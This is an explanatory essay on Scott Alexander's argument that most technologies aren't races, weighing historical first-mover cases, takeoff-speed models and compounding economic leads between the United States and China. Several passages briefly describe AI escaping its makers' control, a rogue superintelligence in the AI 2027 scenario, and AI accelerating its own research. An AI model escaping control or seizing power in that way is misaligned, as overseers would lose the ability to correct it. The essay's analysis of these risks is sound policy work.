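# Scott Alexander's "Most Technologies Aren't Races" and the argument over an AI race

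## The argument for racing and Alexander's reply

In early April 2023, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published a short essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In it he disputes the common argument that slowing the development of artificial intelligence would let China or some other rival "win the race". In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had released an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and the fear of losing to China was a standard objection to such proposals. Alexander replied that the countries that came first with electricity, cars or computers did not go on to rule the others, so an AI comparable to those technologies is not worth racing for. He argued that an AI powerful enough to let its first owner dominate everyone else would also be the most likely to escape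 its owner's control, so safety would matter more than speed in developing it.

### The case against slowing down

The argument for racing holds that a pause, whether set by law or by voluntary agreement, would bind only those who accept it. Others would keep working, and one of them would become the first mover, the country or company that first develops the most capable AI. The first mover would gain power over those who waited, and if it were an authoritarian state, they would regret waiting. Versions of the argument differ on how much power the first mover would gain. Some require only a lasting advantage, a gain in national power that persists after rivals have had time to copy the technology. Others assume a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses.

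Alexander had made the argument himself eight months earlier, in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried that August. He observed that people who fear AI and people who build it move in the same circles, as if Greenpeace and Exxon went to the same parties. Many of those who feared AI believed it could end the world unless someone solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Alexander asked why they did not lobby for rules to hold AI companies back, as environmentalists do with oil companies. His main answer was China, which he called "the biggest problem", because American regulations do not reach it and its government regards leadership in AI as a matter of national security. He framed the choice as OpenAI getting superintelligence in 2040, Facebook getting it in 2044, or China getting it in 2048. An agreement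 with Beijing sounded "really hard" to him, although he conceded to policy specialists that it might be easier than alignment.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the case with far less hesitation two months after Alexander's 2023 essay. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He argues that the Chinese government sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that use through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. He therefore wants companies to build as fast and aggressively as they can, until American and Western AI dominates everywhere, "ultimately inside China itself".

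In July 2025 the Trump administration turned the argument into policy with *America's AI Action Plan*, which begins, "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to a sentence of the plan quoted by Asia Times, the country with the biggest AI ecosystem will set the world's AI standards and gain wealth and military strength. The administration hopes to preserve America's lead by getting allies to adopt American models, chips and standards while denying advanced chips to adversaries.

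Others who hold this view worry more about tyranny than about standards. Panickssery collects several of their statements in *China Derangement Syndrome*. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, points out that autocrats today need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. An autocracy run on AI would not have that limit. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes that the "torch of liberty" will not survive if Xi Jinping gets human-level AI first. Panickssery complains that such statements shift between different fears. China might overthrow Western governments, it might only grow richer and more admired, so that other countries copy its system, or it might only make its own regime impossible to overthrow. Only the first outcome requires a decisive strategic advantage, but Panickssery finds that readers mostly take the warnings to be about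 that one.

### Grace's answer to the 2022 post

Between Alexander's two pieces came a long reply to the first. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, asked whether the situation is an arms race at all. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, used three small games. In each, two players choose whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. The "suicide race" adds certain destruction for everybody if anyone builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race" destruction has a 50% chance. One player's payoffs under these rules are:

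| Game | Build alone | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |

In the arms race, a player does better by building, no matter what the rival does. In the suicide race, a player never gains by building. In the mixed game, the best move is to copy the rival, so two players who can talk to each other have good reason to hold back together.

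The thresholds between these situations follow from the same rules. If *p* is the chance of destruction, building alone yields an expected 9 − 20*p*, compared with 0 for holding back, and building alongside a rival yields −1 − 10*p*, compared with −10. A player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and do whatever the rival does if it is in between. Grace warns that the parameters are made up and that the loss from extinction is far greater than ten times a research budget. A larger loss would lower the 45% threshold but leave the 90% threshold unchanged, because in this game a rival who builds already creates all of the danger.

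That last feature makes racing look better than it should, since a second reckless project would presumably add some danger of its own. Grace's more elaborate model lets each side divide its effort between capability and safety, with part of one side's safety work helping the other. She found settings where racing is the wrong choice even though it sounds clearly right. In one, unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, plus a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival spends nothing on safety. The best strategy in the model is still to put everything into safety, because half of that work carries over to the rival and makes the rival's likely victory less dangerous. The result depends on that carry-over, so a government that expects its rival to ignore its safety research would not accept it. Grace claims only that calling a situation a "race" does not show that going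 faster is wise.

### The essay of 2023

Grace had questioned the risk of running. Alexander now questioned the prize. He opens with a disclaimer, "I'm not an AI policy person", and promises to link to rebuttals from people who are. His argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Suppose AI is a normal transformative technology, on a level with electricity, cars or computers. Those made some inventors and founders rich but gave no country a lasting advantage, so reaching AI late would cost a country little.
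2. Coming second is a disaster only when a technology is binary, so that a country either has it or has nothing comparable. Nuclear weapons were like that. Stealth bombers were not, since America's rivals still had planes, only slightly worse ones. A country two years behind in AI likewise has a worse AI.
3. AI becomes binary only in a fast takeoff, a passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within days or weeks. Recursive self-improvement would drive it: AI improves the methods that produce AI, and progress feeds on itself.
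4. A fast takeoff leaves its makers no time to debug the system at one level before it reaches the next. Whoever sets it off without having solved alignment will probably lose control of it, so alignment matters more than the lead.
5. Nobody can therefore dismiss alignment on the ground that AI is ordinary and also refuse delay on the ground that the race is vital.

Alexander doubted that a fast takeoff would happen. Compute, the processing power that AI systems need, was often the scarce resource, and a program cannot quickly get more chips by rewriting its own code. A slow takeoff would take years and leave rivals some time to respond.

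Alexander thinks people talk about an AI race because they borrowed the idea from transhumanists, who expect technology to change the human condition radically. He says others now "mindlessly repeat it, without asking what assumptions it commits them to". Transhumanists had two reasons to care who came first. First, if unaligned AI could destroy humanity, a company that takes alignment seriously should reach the dangerous level before one that does not. Alexander calls this reason "academic" for as long as nobody knows how to align an AI. Second, some transhumanists expect a singularity, in which AI compresses several millennia of technical progress into a few years. If China were six months ahead at that point, it could have fusion power and starships almost overnight. Alexander says that without either belief, AI is like cars, and no part of American car policy is based on beating China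 to a better car.

Andreessen's essay came later, but it fits the charge rather well. He puts AI "on par with electricity and microchips, and probably beyond those" and thinks it no more likely to come alive than a toaster, yet he calls a Chinese lead the greatest risk of all. He also wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI and holds that AI is "like air", made of mathematics and code that nobody can contain, so it is hard to see how anyone could keep a dominant lead in it.

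Alexander adds a more speculative argument about what happens if a singularity comes and AI stays aligned. He expects so much wealth that fighting over how to divide it would be pointless. He reasons that Xi put Uighurs in camps out of fear of revolt. Nobody could revolt against a ruler who controlled a singularity, so that ruler would have no reason for camps. Any winner who is not a sadist would therefore be acceptable, and Alexander thinks Xi Jinping, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all meet that condition, though he admits that it "is doing a lot of work". Amodei also starts from a ruler who no longer depends on the ruled, but he concludes the opposite, because that dependence has limited rulers' cruelty. Several of Alexander's readers were pessimistic too. One quoted C. S. Lewis on tyrants who torment people for the victims' own good, which requires no sadism. This is the weakest part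 of the essay, but the numbered argument does not depend on it.

### Whether the two cases cover everything

That argument is a dilemma, and it fails because it omits a middle case. AI might give a first mover much more than the light bulb gave Edison's America but much less than mastery of the world. A commenter at Astral Codex Ten observed that everything looks small next to a singularity, but that "China gets a 40% economic boost" looks huge to people who set the singularity aside. Politicians are also used to worrying about that sort of thing.

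Racing makes sense when the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by the value of coming first, exceeds the extra chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm it would do. If AI is like electricity, coming first has little value and racing isn't justified. In a fast takeoff the value is enormous, but so is the danger. Someone between these views, who thinks the value is large and the danger close to zero, can dismiss alignment and oppose delay without contradiction. Another commenter unkindly described this position as risking catastrophe for a chance at "one decade of 10% higher GDP". Someone who holds it may be badly wrong about the danger, but that would be a mistake about probability, not the mistake in logic that Alexander accused his opponents of making.

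The American government's plan belongs in this middle region. Standards, exports and military benefits don't require a singularity. The plan also includes investment in research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, so the government is not dismissing alignment outright.

Within days Alexander partly conceded to his critics. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 271*, which Scene Wiki dates to 9 April 2023, he agreed that "any technology with military applications is more than zero a race". He still thought that under most assumptions AI was a race only in the sense that stealth aircraft are. The dispute is now about how much of a race AI is, and the comparison helps him less than he seems to think, because governments do not normally put off building stealth aircraft just because a rival's planes will be only slightly better. He had already allowed in the original essay that AI "might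 tip the balance of a badly timed war". For a government that expects such a war, whether AI would do so is the main question. Roggeveen, who directs the security programme at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says the answer depends on two judgements: whether AI will be a "super weapon" that eclipses nuclear arms, and whether the United States and China are in an existential struggle like the Second World War or a contest for advantage like the Cold War.

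Alexander's argument about fast takeoffs has a gap too. He reports that everyone he knows who believes in fast takeoffs is a "doomer", someone who expects AI to end in disaster, but that only describes his acquaintances. His actual argument is that a fast takeoff leaves too little time for debugging. This is a good argument, but it shows only that someone must solve alignment first, not who should be ahead in the meantime. Alexander grants that if cooperation fails, the second-best outcome is for "the good guys" to win. Aschenbrenner, who thinks American leadership is the only realistic path to safe AI, can accept everything Alexander says about the danger and treat it as a reason to race. They disagree about whether a country can race and be careful at the same time. By December 2025, Alexander himself was arguing that the more important AI is, the more it matters that the free world gets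 it first, in an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025). By then, he defended safety rules on the grounds that they would slow AI development too little to matter.

Alexander supports the word "most" in his title with three technologies, and names nuclear weapons and perhaps radar as exceptions. He does not say how he picked them, and he makes no count. Even a proper count would not settle much, since AI could still be an exception if nine technologies in ten gave no country a lasting advantage. But given his examples, it is fair to ask anyone who expects AI to reward the first mover how it differs from the car, which did not. A commenter called Erusian instead disputed the examples, answering that "those were all races".

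## Whether being first in earlier technologies brought lasting power

Erusian, a commenter on the essay at Astral Codex Ten, said Britain won the electricity race and the United States won the races for cars and computers. Another commenter asked how to tell a real race from a case where one country was merely early, and suggested that in a real race, the winner exploits its lead so well that the loser "really wished they had won". Erusian conceded that the advantages lasted only a few decades, but replied that a war can happen in that time.

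That gives up most of the claim to a lasting advantage, but not the claim that a temporary lead can decide a war fought while it lasts, which governments take just as seriously. Alexander's six examples differ widely in how long the lead lasted and what advantage it gave. In several of them, the country that invented the technology was not the first to use it widely.

| Technology | Who was first | How long rivals took | What the lead bought |
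|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | No single country; Britain was among the leaders in military use | Russia matched Britain's 1910 output per head in 1930 | Better gunnery, communications and codebreaking in the First World War |
| Cars | Germany invented them; the United States first mass-produced them | Until the 1960s, by Erusian's estimate | Plentiful trucks in the Second World War |
| Computers | Britain and the United States, in the 1940s | Decades, and still incomplete in software | Codebreaking, then a dominant industry |
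| Radar | Several countries in the 1930s; Britain first built a national air defence around it | Almost no time for the device itself | Warning of air raids in 1940 |
| Nuclear weapons | United States, 1945 | Four years (Soviet Union) | A part in Japan's surrender |
| Stealth aircraft | United States, 1980s | About 35 years (China) | Strikes on heavily defended targets |

### Cars and trucks

Alexander points out that Toyota and Tesla later became as important as the firms of the pioneers Karl Benz and Henry Ford. Erusian replied that America had an almost unchallenged lead from about 1900 until the 1960s, a period that included "two rather consequential wars". By the Second World War, trucks outnumbered horses in the American army but not in the German army, although Hitler badly wanted to mechanise it.

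Other readers thought Erusian had mistaken a symptom for a cause. One cited Adam Tooze's history *The Wages of Destruction*, which attributes the German army's reliance on horses to a shortage of oil and an economy less industrialised than Britain's or America's. A weak industrial base would explain both the shortage of trucks and the defeat. Another reader added that the Germans had fewer horses than the Allies in the First World War, partly because they could not spare the feed. The British blockade made fodder scarce in that war and fuel scarce in the next, and slow progress with engines can hardly explain both shortages.

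Benz built the first car in Germany in 1886. According to one commenter, the first American car came seven years later, and America took a real lead only with Ford's Model T in 1908. Erusian answered that the winner is whoever first makes a useful version on a large scale, since otherwise the AI race ended with a program written in 1951. That definition is sensible, but it makes the winner more or less the country with the biggest factories and the richest customers. Such a country would probably have led the car industry in 1950 even if Ford had never lived, so Erusian seems mostly wrong about the race, though right about the trucks.

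The wide use of cars may also have helped the American army. One commenter suggests that most American recruits already knew how to drive and that their tanks handled more or less like cars, while German tanks needed specially trained crews. The commenter admits that some of this impression comes from war films. Research on electricity offers better evidence that armies draw on skills from civilian life.

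### Electricity in Britain and Russia

Alexander wrote that Edison's success "didn't even especially advantage America". Among readers who disagreed, Erusian named Britain as the winner, while another commenter, probably Tatu Ahponen, thought early electrification had helped America by making it look like the country of progress. Alexander saw no strong argument for either.

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) examine which armies gained from electricity, and why. They treat it as a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads into most industries and brings its full benefits only after other technologies have changed to fit it. They expect such a technology to strengthen armies over decades, through many small improvements and higher factory output. Armies that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology should gain most, because most of the engineers,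 suppliers and experience are there.

The 2021 draft of the study, *Engines of Power*, reports that by 1914 about half the ships in Britain's battle fleet could each aim and fire their guns from one central position. It also reports that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and 55% in 1919. This shift made weapons much easier to mass-produce. Contemporaries had expected more dramatic effects. The inventor of the Gatling gun, for example, imagined an electrical machine that would kill whole armies at the flip of a switch.

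Ding and Dafoe test their theory by comparing Britain with Russia. In 1904 the Russians jammed the radios of Japanese warships, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat. Ten years later, at Tannenberg, the Germans destroyed a Russian army and took about 100,000 prisoners. One of the two main Russian armies there had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines, and the Germans could read Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt them. The Russian military had tried hard to avoid this by paying for research, training scientists and buying more electricity than any other customer. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported its high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments until the war cut off the supply. Russia's electricity output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

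Russia was also poorer than Britain in general, so Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which appeared in the same years but had few uses outside war. Russia nearly kept up in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some as good as any abroad. This makes it less likely that poverty or a backward officer corps explains everything. The check is imperfect, because Russia relied on Germany for submarine engines too, and a submarine fleet needs far fewer skilled people than an electrified army. The figure for 1930 should also be treated with caution, because the revolution and civil war would have delayed electrification whatever the state of the industry in 1914.

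Russia was first with an important military use of electricity and got very little from it. Alexander is right that every developed country has electricity now, but its later spread did not help the Russian soldiers defeated at Tannenberg in 1914.

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, expects technologies of this kind to weaken the advantage of being first. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) argues that commercial technologies spread quickly because companies sell them abroad and foreign competitors copy them for profit. Demand for fast shipping gave many countries dense railway networks in the 19th century, so no army could keep an advantage in railways for long. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, the gap between leading and lagging armies should shrink. Horowitz adds that the advantage could last if the most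 important uses come from secret defence research, or if only the richest countries can afford the computing.

Ding and Dafoe reply that an army does not catch up by buying a dynamo. They and Horowitz disagree less than it first appears, since he is mainly describing access to a technology and they are describing its use. His own examples show the difference. Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used its planes mostly as spotters for battleships, and the United States and Japan discovered that a carrier could be a floating airfield.

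### Computers and the rise of great powers

Alexander's readers pressed him hardest on computers. He had written that the home towns of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates became technology hubs, but that the balance of power did not change, except perhaps while British machines were breaking the Enigma code. One reader replied that having a technology hub amounts to winning, because other countries find its concentration of skill and money almost impossible to reproduce. American intelligence agencies can draw on that concentration, and the Starlink satellite network and the messaging app Signal were in use at the front in Ukraine. Erusian added that in the 1970s the Soviet Union stopped developing its own computers and copied Western designs. A commenter who is probably Ahponen gave an example of cultural power, in which Finns posted Black Lives Matter squares on Instagram and other Finns mocked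 them on YouTube, both American platforms.

Alexander answered that America's lead came from its wealth and good policy. He wrote that if Bolivia had invented the first decade of computer hardware, the industry would still have ended up in America. He thought Chinese technology companies were about as good as American ones despite starting decades later and facing tariffs and other barriers. A reader saw a tension between the claim that wealth and good policy were bound to bring the industry to America and the success of Taiwan and China. If latecomers can succeed, America's wealth did not decide the outcome either. Alexander's answer is plausible, but it rests on a hypothetical that nobody can test.

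In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Yet Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005 the American rate of computer use was nearly double Japan's. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding argues from cases like this that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy than by inventing it or dominating the newest industry. In the late 19th century Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by using machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, with many ordinary engineers to keep the machines running.

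Ding's theory is a problem for Alexander because it implies that ordinary transformative technologies have, over several decades, changed which country was strongest. It also weakens the case for racing, because it implies that the date of invention mattered little. A country could be first to build the most capable AI and still gain less from it than a rival whose hospitals, factories and army learned to use it.

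The Industrial Revolution is the hardest case for Alexander, and he left it out. A commenter, probably Jumpingjacksplash, wrote that "the West won the gunboat race" and that the result devastated every other civilisation. Some good replies point out that gunboats were only one of many Western advantages, along with navigation, medicine and bookkeeping. Most of the people Britain colonised also did not know that an industrial revolution was happening until it was too late, while the continental powers copied British technology and stayed independent. Governments now watch one another's laboratories closely, so a surprise on that scale is less likely.

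The same commenter suggested telling the cases apart by comparing how long a country needs to turn a technology into power with how long others need to copy it. Electricity and cars took decades to become useful in war, and by then rivals had them, whereas a weapon can be useful at once.

### Radar and the bomb

Alexander allows that Britain may have won a race for radar, but adds that the Axis did not know about it and was not competing. In fact Germany had working radar of its own when the war began. Britain gained more from radar because it organised it better and kept improving it. Its advantage in 1940 came from a network of coastal stations, telephone lines and control rooms that directed fighter pilots. The work had started when the Air Ministry, fearing that a rumour of a German electric "death ray" was true, asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt to look into it. As Ding and Dafoe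 recount, he dismissed the ray and recommended using radio to detect aircraft instead. The Allies went on spending heavily on radar. The American wartime research office put $128 million of its $457 million budget into radar and radar countermeasures, and by one estimate Allied countermeasures made German anti-aircraft fire 70% to 75% less effective.

Nuclear weapons are Alexander's main exception. The United States tested one in July 1945, the Soviet Union in August 1949, Britain in October 1952, France in February 1960 and China in October 1964. Alexander writes that America's short lead was "enough to win World War II", which readers disputed at length. Germany had surrendered two months before the first test and Japan was already losing, so the bomb did not decide who would win, though it probably shortened the war. Some commenters credit Japan's surrender chiefly to the Soviet declaration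 of war, which came in the same week as the two bombings. Emperor Hirohito gave both explanations, telling the public about a "new and most cruel bomb" and the armed forces about the Soviet attack, without mentioning the bomb. Historians still disagree about how much each mattered.

The American nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a better test, since no country has held a clearer lead in a more powerful weapon. It did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. It may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin would have ordered one. One commenter argues that the monopoly, victory in the war and undamaged factories together let America design a world order that has largely survived. The mathematician John von Neumann and a few others favoured attacking the Soviet Union before its arsenal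 grew, but the government never did. It is therefore unknown whether the monopoly gave America a decisive strategic advantage, and it may well not have, since so few bombs were available at first.

That shortage bears on Alexander's claim that the bomb was "binary". One reader noted that the firebombing of Tokyo was at least as deadly as either atomic attack, and that after Nagasaki the United States had briefly used up its whole arsenal. On this view, the bomb's importance came mainly from later mass production, larger yields and missiles. Another reader replied that the raid on Tokyo was close to the most that firebombing could do, whereas Hiroshima was close to the least that a nuclear weapon could do. Both can be right. A country either has a bomb or does not, but the power a bomb confers grew over a decade or more, which gave rivals time to catch up. America also helped them by using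 the bomb, which showed every other government that such a project could succeed, and spies gave the Soviet Union much of the other information it needed.

### Stealth aircraft

Alexander compares AI to the stealth bomber. He writes at Astral Codex Ten that, outside a fast takeoff, "you can just steal the tech and catch up". A reader called this an ironic choice of example. The American F-117 entered service in the 1980s and bombed Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, while China's first operational unit of J-20 stealth fighters was formed in 2018. Among Alexander's examples, stealth is the one that took a major power longest to steal and catch up on when it was trying.

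Horowitz would expect this, since stealth is expensive and complex and has no commercial use to help it spread. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli go further in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), arguing that weapons have become harder to copy as they have become more complex. They compare China's attempt to match the American F-22 fighter with imperial Germany's response to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906. Germany had comparable ships within about three years. In their judgement, China still fell short after decades of effort and with the help of cyber espionage, because stolen designs leave out much of what engineers and factories learn by doing the work. If they are right, countries can't be expected to copy weapons today as quickly as they did in earlier centuries.

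China has narrowed the gap since they wrote. By the mid-2020s it had, by outside estimates, more J-20s than the total number of F-22s the United States built, and it had introduced a second stealth fighter, the J-35. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these planes hide from radar, so the numbers do not refute Gilli and Gilli, but they do show that the delay was not permanent. A rival can also reduce an aircraft's value without building the same one. China and Russia invested in radars and missiles meant to find stealth planes, and in 1999 a Serbian crew shot down an F-117 with a Soviet missile system designed decades earlier.

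The American lead in stealth was long and helped in wars against weaker states, but it never gave the United States the power to dictate to Moscow or Beijing. The American nuclear monopoly was a short lead in an enormously powerful weapon. Alexander tends to conflate the length of a lead with its value.

In the open thread at Astral Codex Ten, Alexander made a partial concession in response to Erusian, Ahponen, Jumpingjacksplash and Ding and Dafoe, whom he credited with "good pushback". He kept the comparison with stealth and insisted that AI would be an "existential threat" to the country that came second only if one borrowed assumptions from the singularity. The comparison fairly reflects stealth's effect on China and Russia, but it also commits him to a lead that lasted more than thirty years, much longer than the two-year gap in AI that he had in mind.

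## When a lead in AI could be decisive

Alexander acknowledges two cases in which coming first in AI would matter far more than it did with stealth aircraft. One is a contest between developers who know how to align a powerful AI and developers who do not care to. The other is a fast takeoff, which could turn a six-month lead into a total one overnight.

The first case supports racing less than it seems to, because a company that cares about safety but cannot yet align its AI would reach the danger sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked with Alexander, suggested in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a responsible winner with an aligned AI could refrain from taking over the world and help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AI projects. Everyone else would have to trust the winner to do no more than that.

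Alexander objects to the second case by citing the shortage of compute and the lack of time for debugging. On Astral Codex Ten, he describes a system that rewrites its code many times in one night and jumps from level N to "level N + 1,000,000". If its makers lose control, it hardly matters which country it started in, so anyone who believes in such a takeoff should fear the AI more than China.

### The speed of a slow takeoff

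Two months later, Alexander began to give up the contrast between fast and slow takeoff. In June 2023, he reviewed a report by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, and called the review "penance" for having described this kind of takeoff as slow. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and to become significantly superhuman within another year. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

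One of Davidson's calculations shows how progress could become so fast. Suppose 20,000 good researchers need two years to double the quality of AI software, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. Suppose also that a doubling is a hundred times harder by the time AI reaches human level, and so takes 4 million researcher-years. Training an AI needs so much more compute than running it that a tenth of the chips used for training could run 100 million copies. Dividing the work among those copies gives about two weeks for the next doubling, though Davidson puts it at roughly a month.

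That assumes the copies don't have to wait for chips to run their experiments, which was Alexander's original worry. Davidson handles the worry with a standard equation from economics, in which a parameter ρ measures how well one input can replace another. He sets it at −0.5, so extra researchers are a poor substitute for scarce compute. In a simplified version, let *L* be research labour and *K* compute, both starting at 1 and carrying equal weight. The speed of research is then

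(0.5*L*^−0.5 + 0.5*K*^−0.5)^−2.

If labour rises a hundredfold and compute stays fixed, research goes only 3.3 times faster, and no amount of labour can make it more than four times faster. This supports Alexander's point about chips, but it doesn't rule out a takeoff, because better software gets more out of each chip and AI can help to design and pay for new ones. When Alexander tried different settings in Davidson's full model, most of them still produced an explosion. The model's "conservative" settings prevented it, but he couldn't work out which of them made the difference.

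By April 2025, Alexander had helped describe such an explosion himself. He did much of the writing for *AI 2027*, a scenario from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research while the United States competes with China. In one ending, the American government races on and helps bring about a rogue superintelligence. In the other, officials slow down and supervise alignment more closely. Alexander may not have believed every date in the scenario, but he plainly took it seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he wrote that if *AI 2027* is right, the world could go from "basically normal" to being controlled by an incomprehensible superintelligence within a year or two.

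A takeoff of that length fits neither half of the dilemma he posed in 2023. Rivals might not have time to catch up, so a lead could be decisive. But developers would have months to test and correct each system before the next, so losing control would be much less certain than in an overnight takeoff. Someone who expects this kind of takeoff can reasonably worry about both China and alignment.

### Leads that compound

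Kokotajlo had argued in 2019 that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He accepted a forecast by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. From there he reasoned in three steps:

1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860.
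2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years is worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.
3. Leaks and spying depend on people, so they will not speed up nearly as much. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb.

He put the chance that one project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more. But by January 2021 he had found a mistake in the argument, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the acceleration comes from a wind blowing on both cars, which corresponds to most discoveries being public, the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically as both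 speed up. Keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years in the 20th century.

Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start would probably have enough of a lead. After his correction, the question is how much of its progress the leader can keep to itself, rather than who starts first.

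In July 2026, Alexander gave his own example of a compounding lead while explaining why an agreement with China would have to cover economic growth. If America grew by 150% a year and China by 100%, he wrote, America would be nine times bigger after ten years and "could easily crush its rival". If the two economies start equal, the ratio after ten years is (2.5/2)^10, or about 9.3, because America's output multiplies by 2.5 each year and China's by 2. The last column of the table shows how long China would take, at its own growth rate, to reach America's current size.

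| Time elapsed | America at 150% a year | China at 100% a year | Ratio | China's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 4 months |
| 5 years | 98 | 32 | 3.1 | 1.6 years |
| 10 years | 9,537 | 1,024 | 9.3 | 3.2 years |

A country 3.2 years behind would face an economy nine times as large as its own, though the delay sounds similar to the gap in stealth aircraft that Alexander had once treated as tolerable. This is a good objection to his own claim that a country two years behind merely has slightly worse AI. Such a lead would not automatically be decisive, since a much smaller country with nuclear weapons can still deter a larger one.

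The example also counts against the usual argument for hurrying, because the advantage comes entirely from growing faster, not from starting earlier. If both countries grew by 100% a year and America started a year sooner, it would stay exactly twice as big forever. If America instead started two years early and grew by 100% a year while China grew by 150%, America would be four times as big when China began, but China would overtake it a little over six years later. On these assumptions, the country that improves faster eventually wins, and starting first gives a lasting advantage only if it also speeds up improvement.

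In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examines one way that might happen. Once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up. He uses the equation *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is a country's starting output and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is then proportional to the size of the economy. Suppose one economy starts out twice as big as another. Halfway to the time when the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, it is three times as big as the smaller one, and nine-tenths of the way there it is eleven times as big. No real economy would reach infinite output, but following even part of this curve would leave the smaller economy far behind.

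In this model the advantage goes to the biggest economy, which may not be the first to develop the AI. Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. He finds it plausible that leading in AI could raise the American share above half, and notes that the United States and its allies together already exceed that.

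Davidson takes more seriously the objection that others would copy the leader's technology. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason before answering, it published a graph showing how the model's results improved with more computing at the time of use. That graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. American AI would also need foreign factories and workers, and if a German factory used it to learn how to build advanced robots, the robots would be in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leader probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology spreading, which companies competing for foreign customers would resist.

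In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND researcher Tobias Sytsma simulated competition between two blocs 4,000 times to find out when such a lead would grow and when it would fade. The simulations varied how quickly technology spread, how much AI learned from use and how fast income turned into more computing hardware. The blocs converged in only about a fifth of the runs. In about half, the leader became at least a hundred times richer within 20 years.

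Those proportions are not probabilities, because the high rate of dominance comes largely from how often the model assumes an explosion. Sytsma drew the strength of self-improvement evenly from a range in which about five-eighths of the values make the technology gap feed on itself. That feedback was present in 96% of the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap. Only 82 runs without it ended in such a gap, out of the roughly 1,500 one would expect to lack it.

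The result most relevant to racing is that extending the head start from 3 to 24 months hardly changed how often the blocs converged. It did make the gaps larger, raising the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62% when investment adjusted quickly. A longer lead therefore does little to create the conditions for divergence, but it matters a good deal if they already exist. Sytsma gives the initial advantages only to the leader, so the simulations do not test what happens when the latecomer improves faster. They also assume that nobody loses control of the AI.

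### AI research done by AI

By late 2026, researchers could measure some of the feedback that these models assume. The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), where "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent a further speed-up. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also thought much of the redacted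 material was open to several interpretations.

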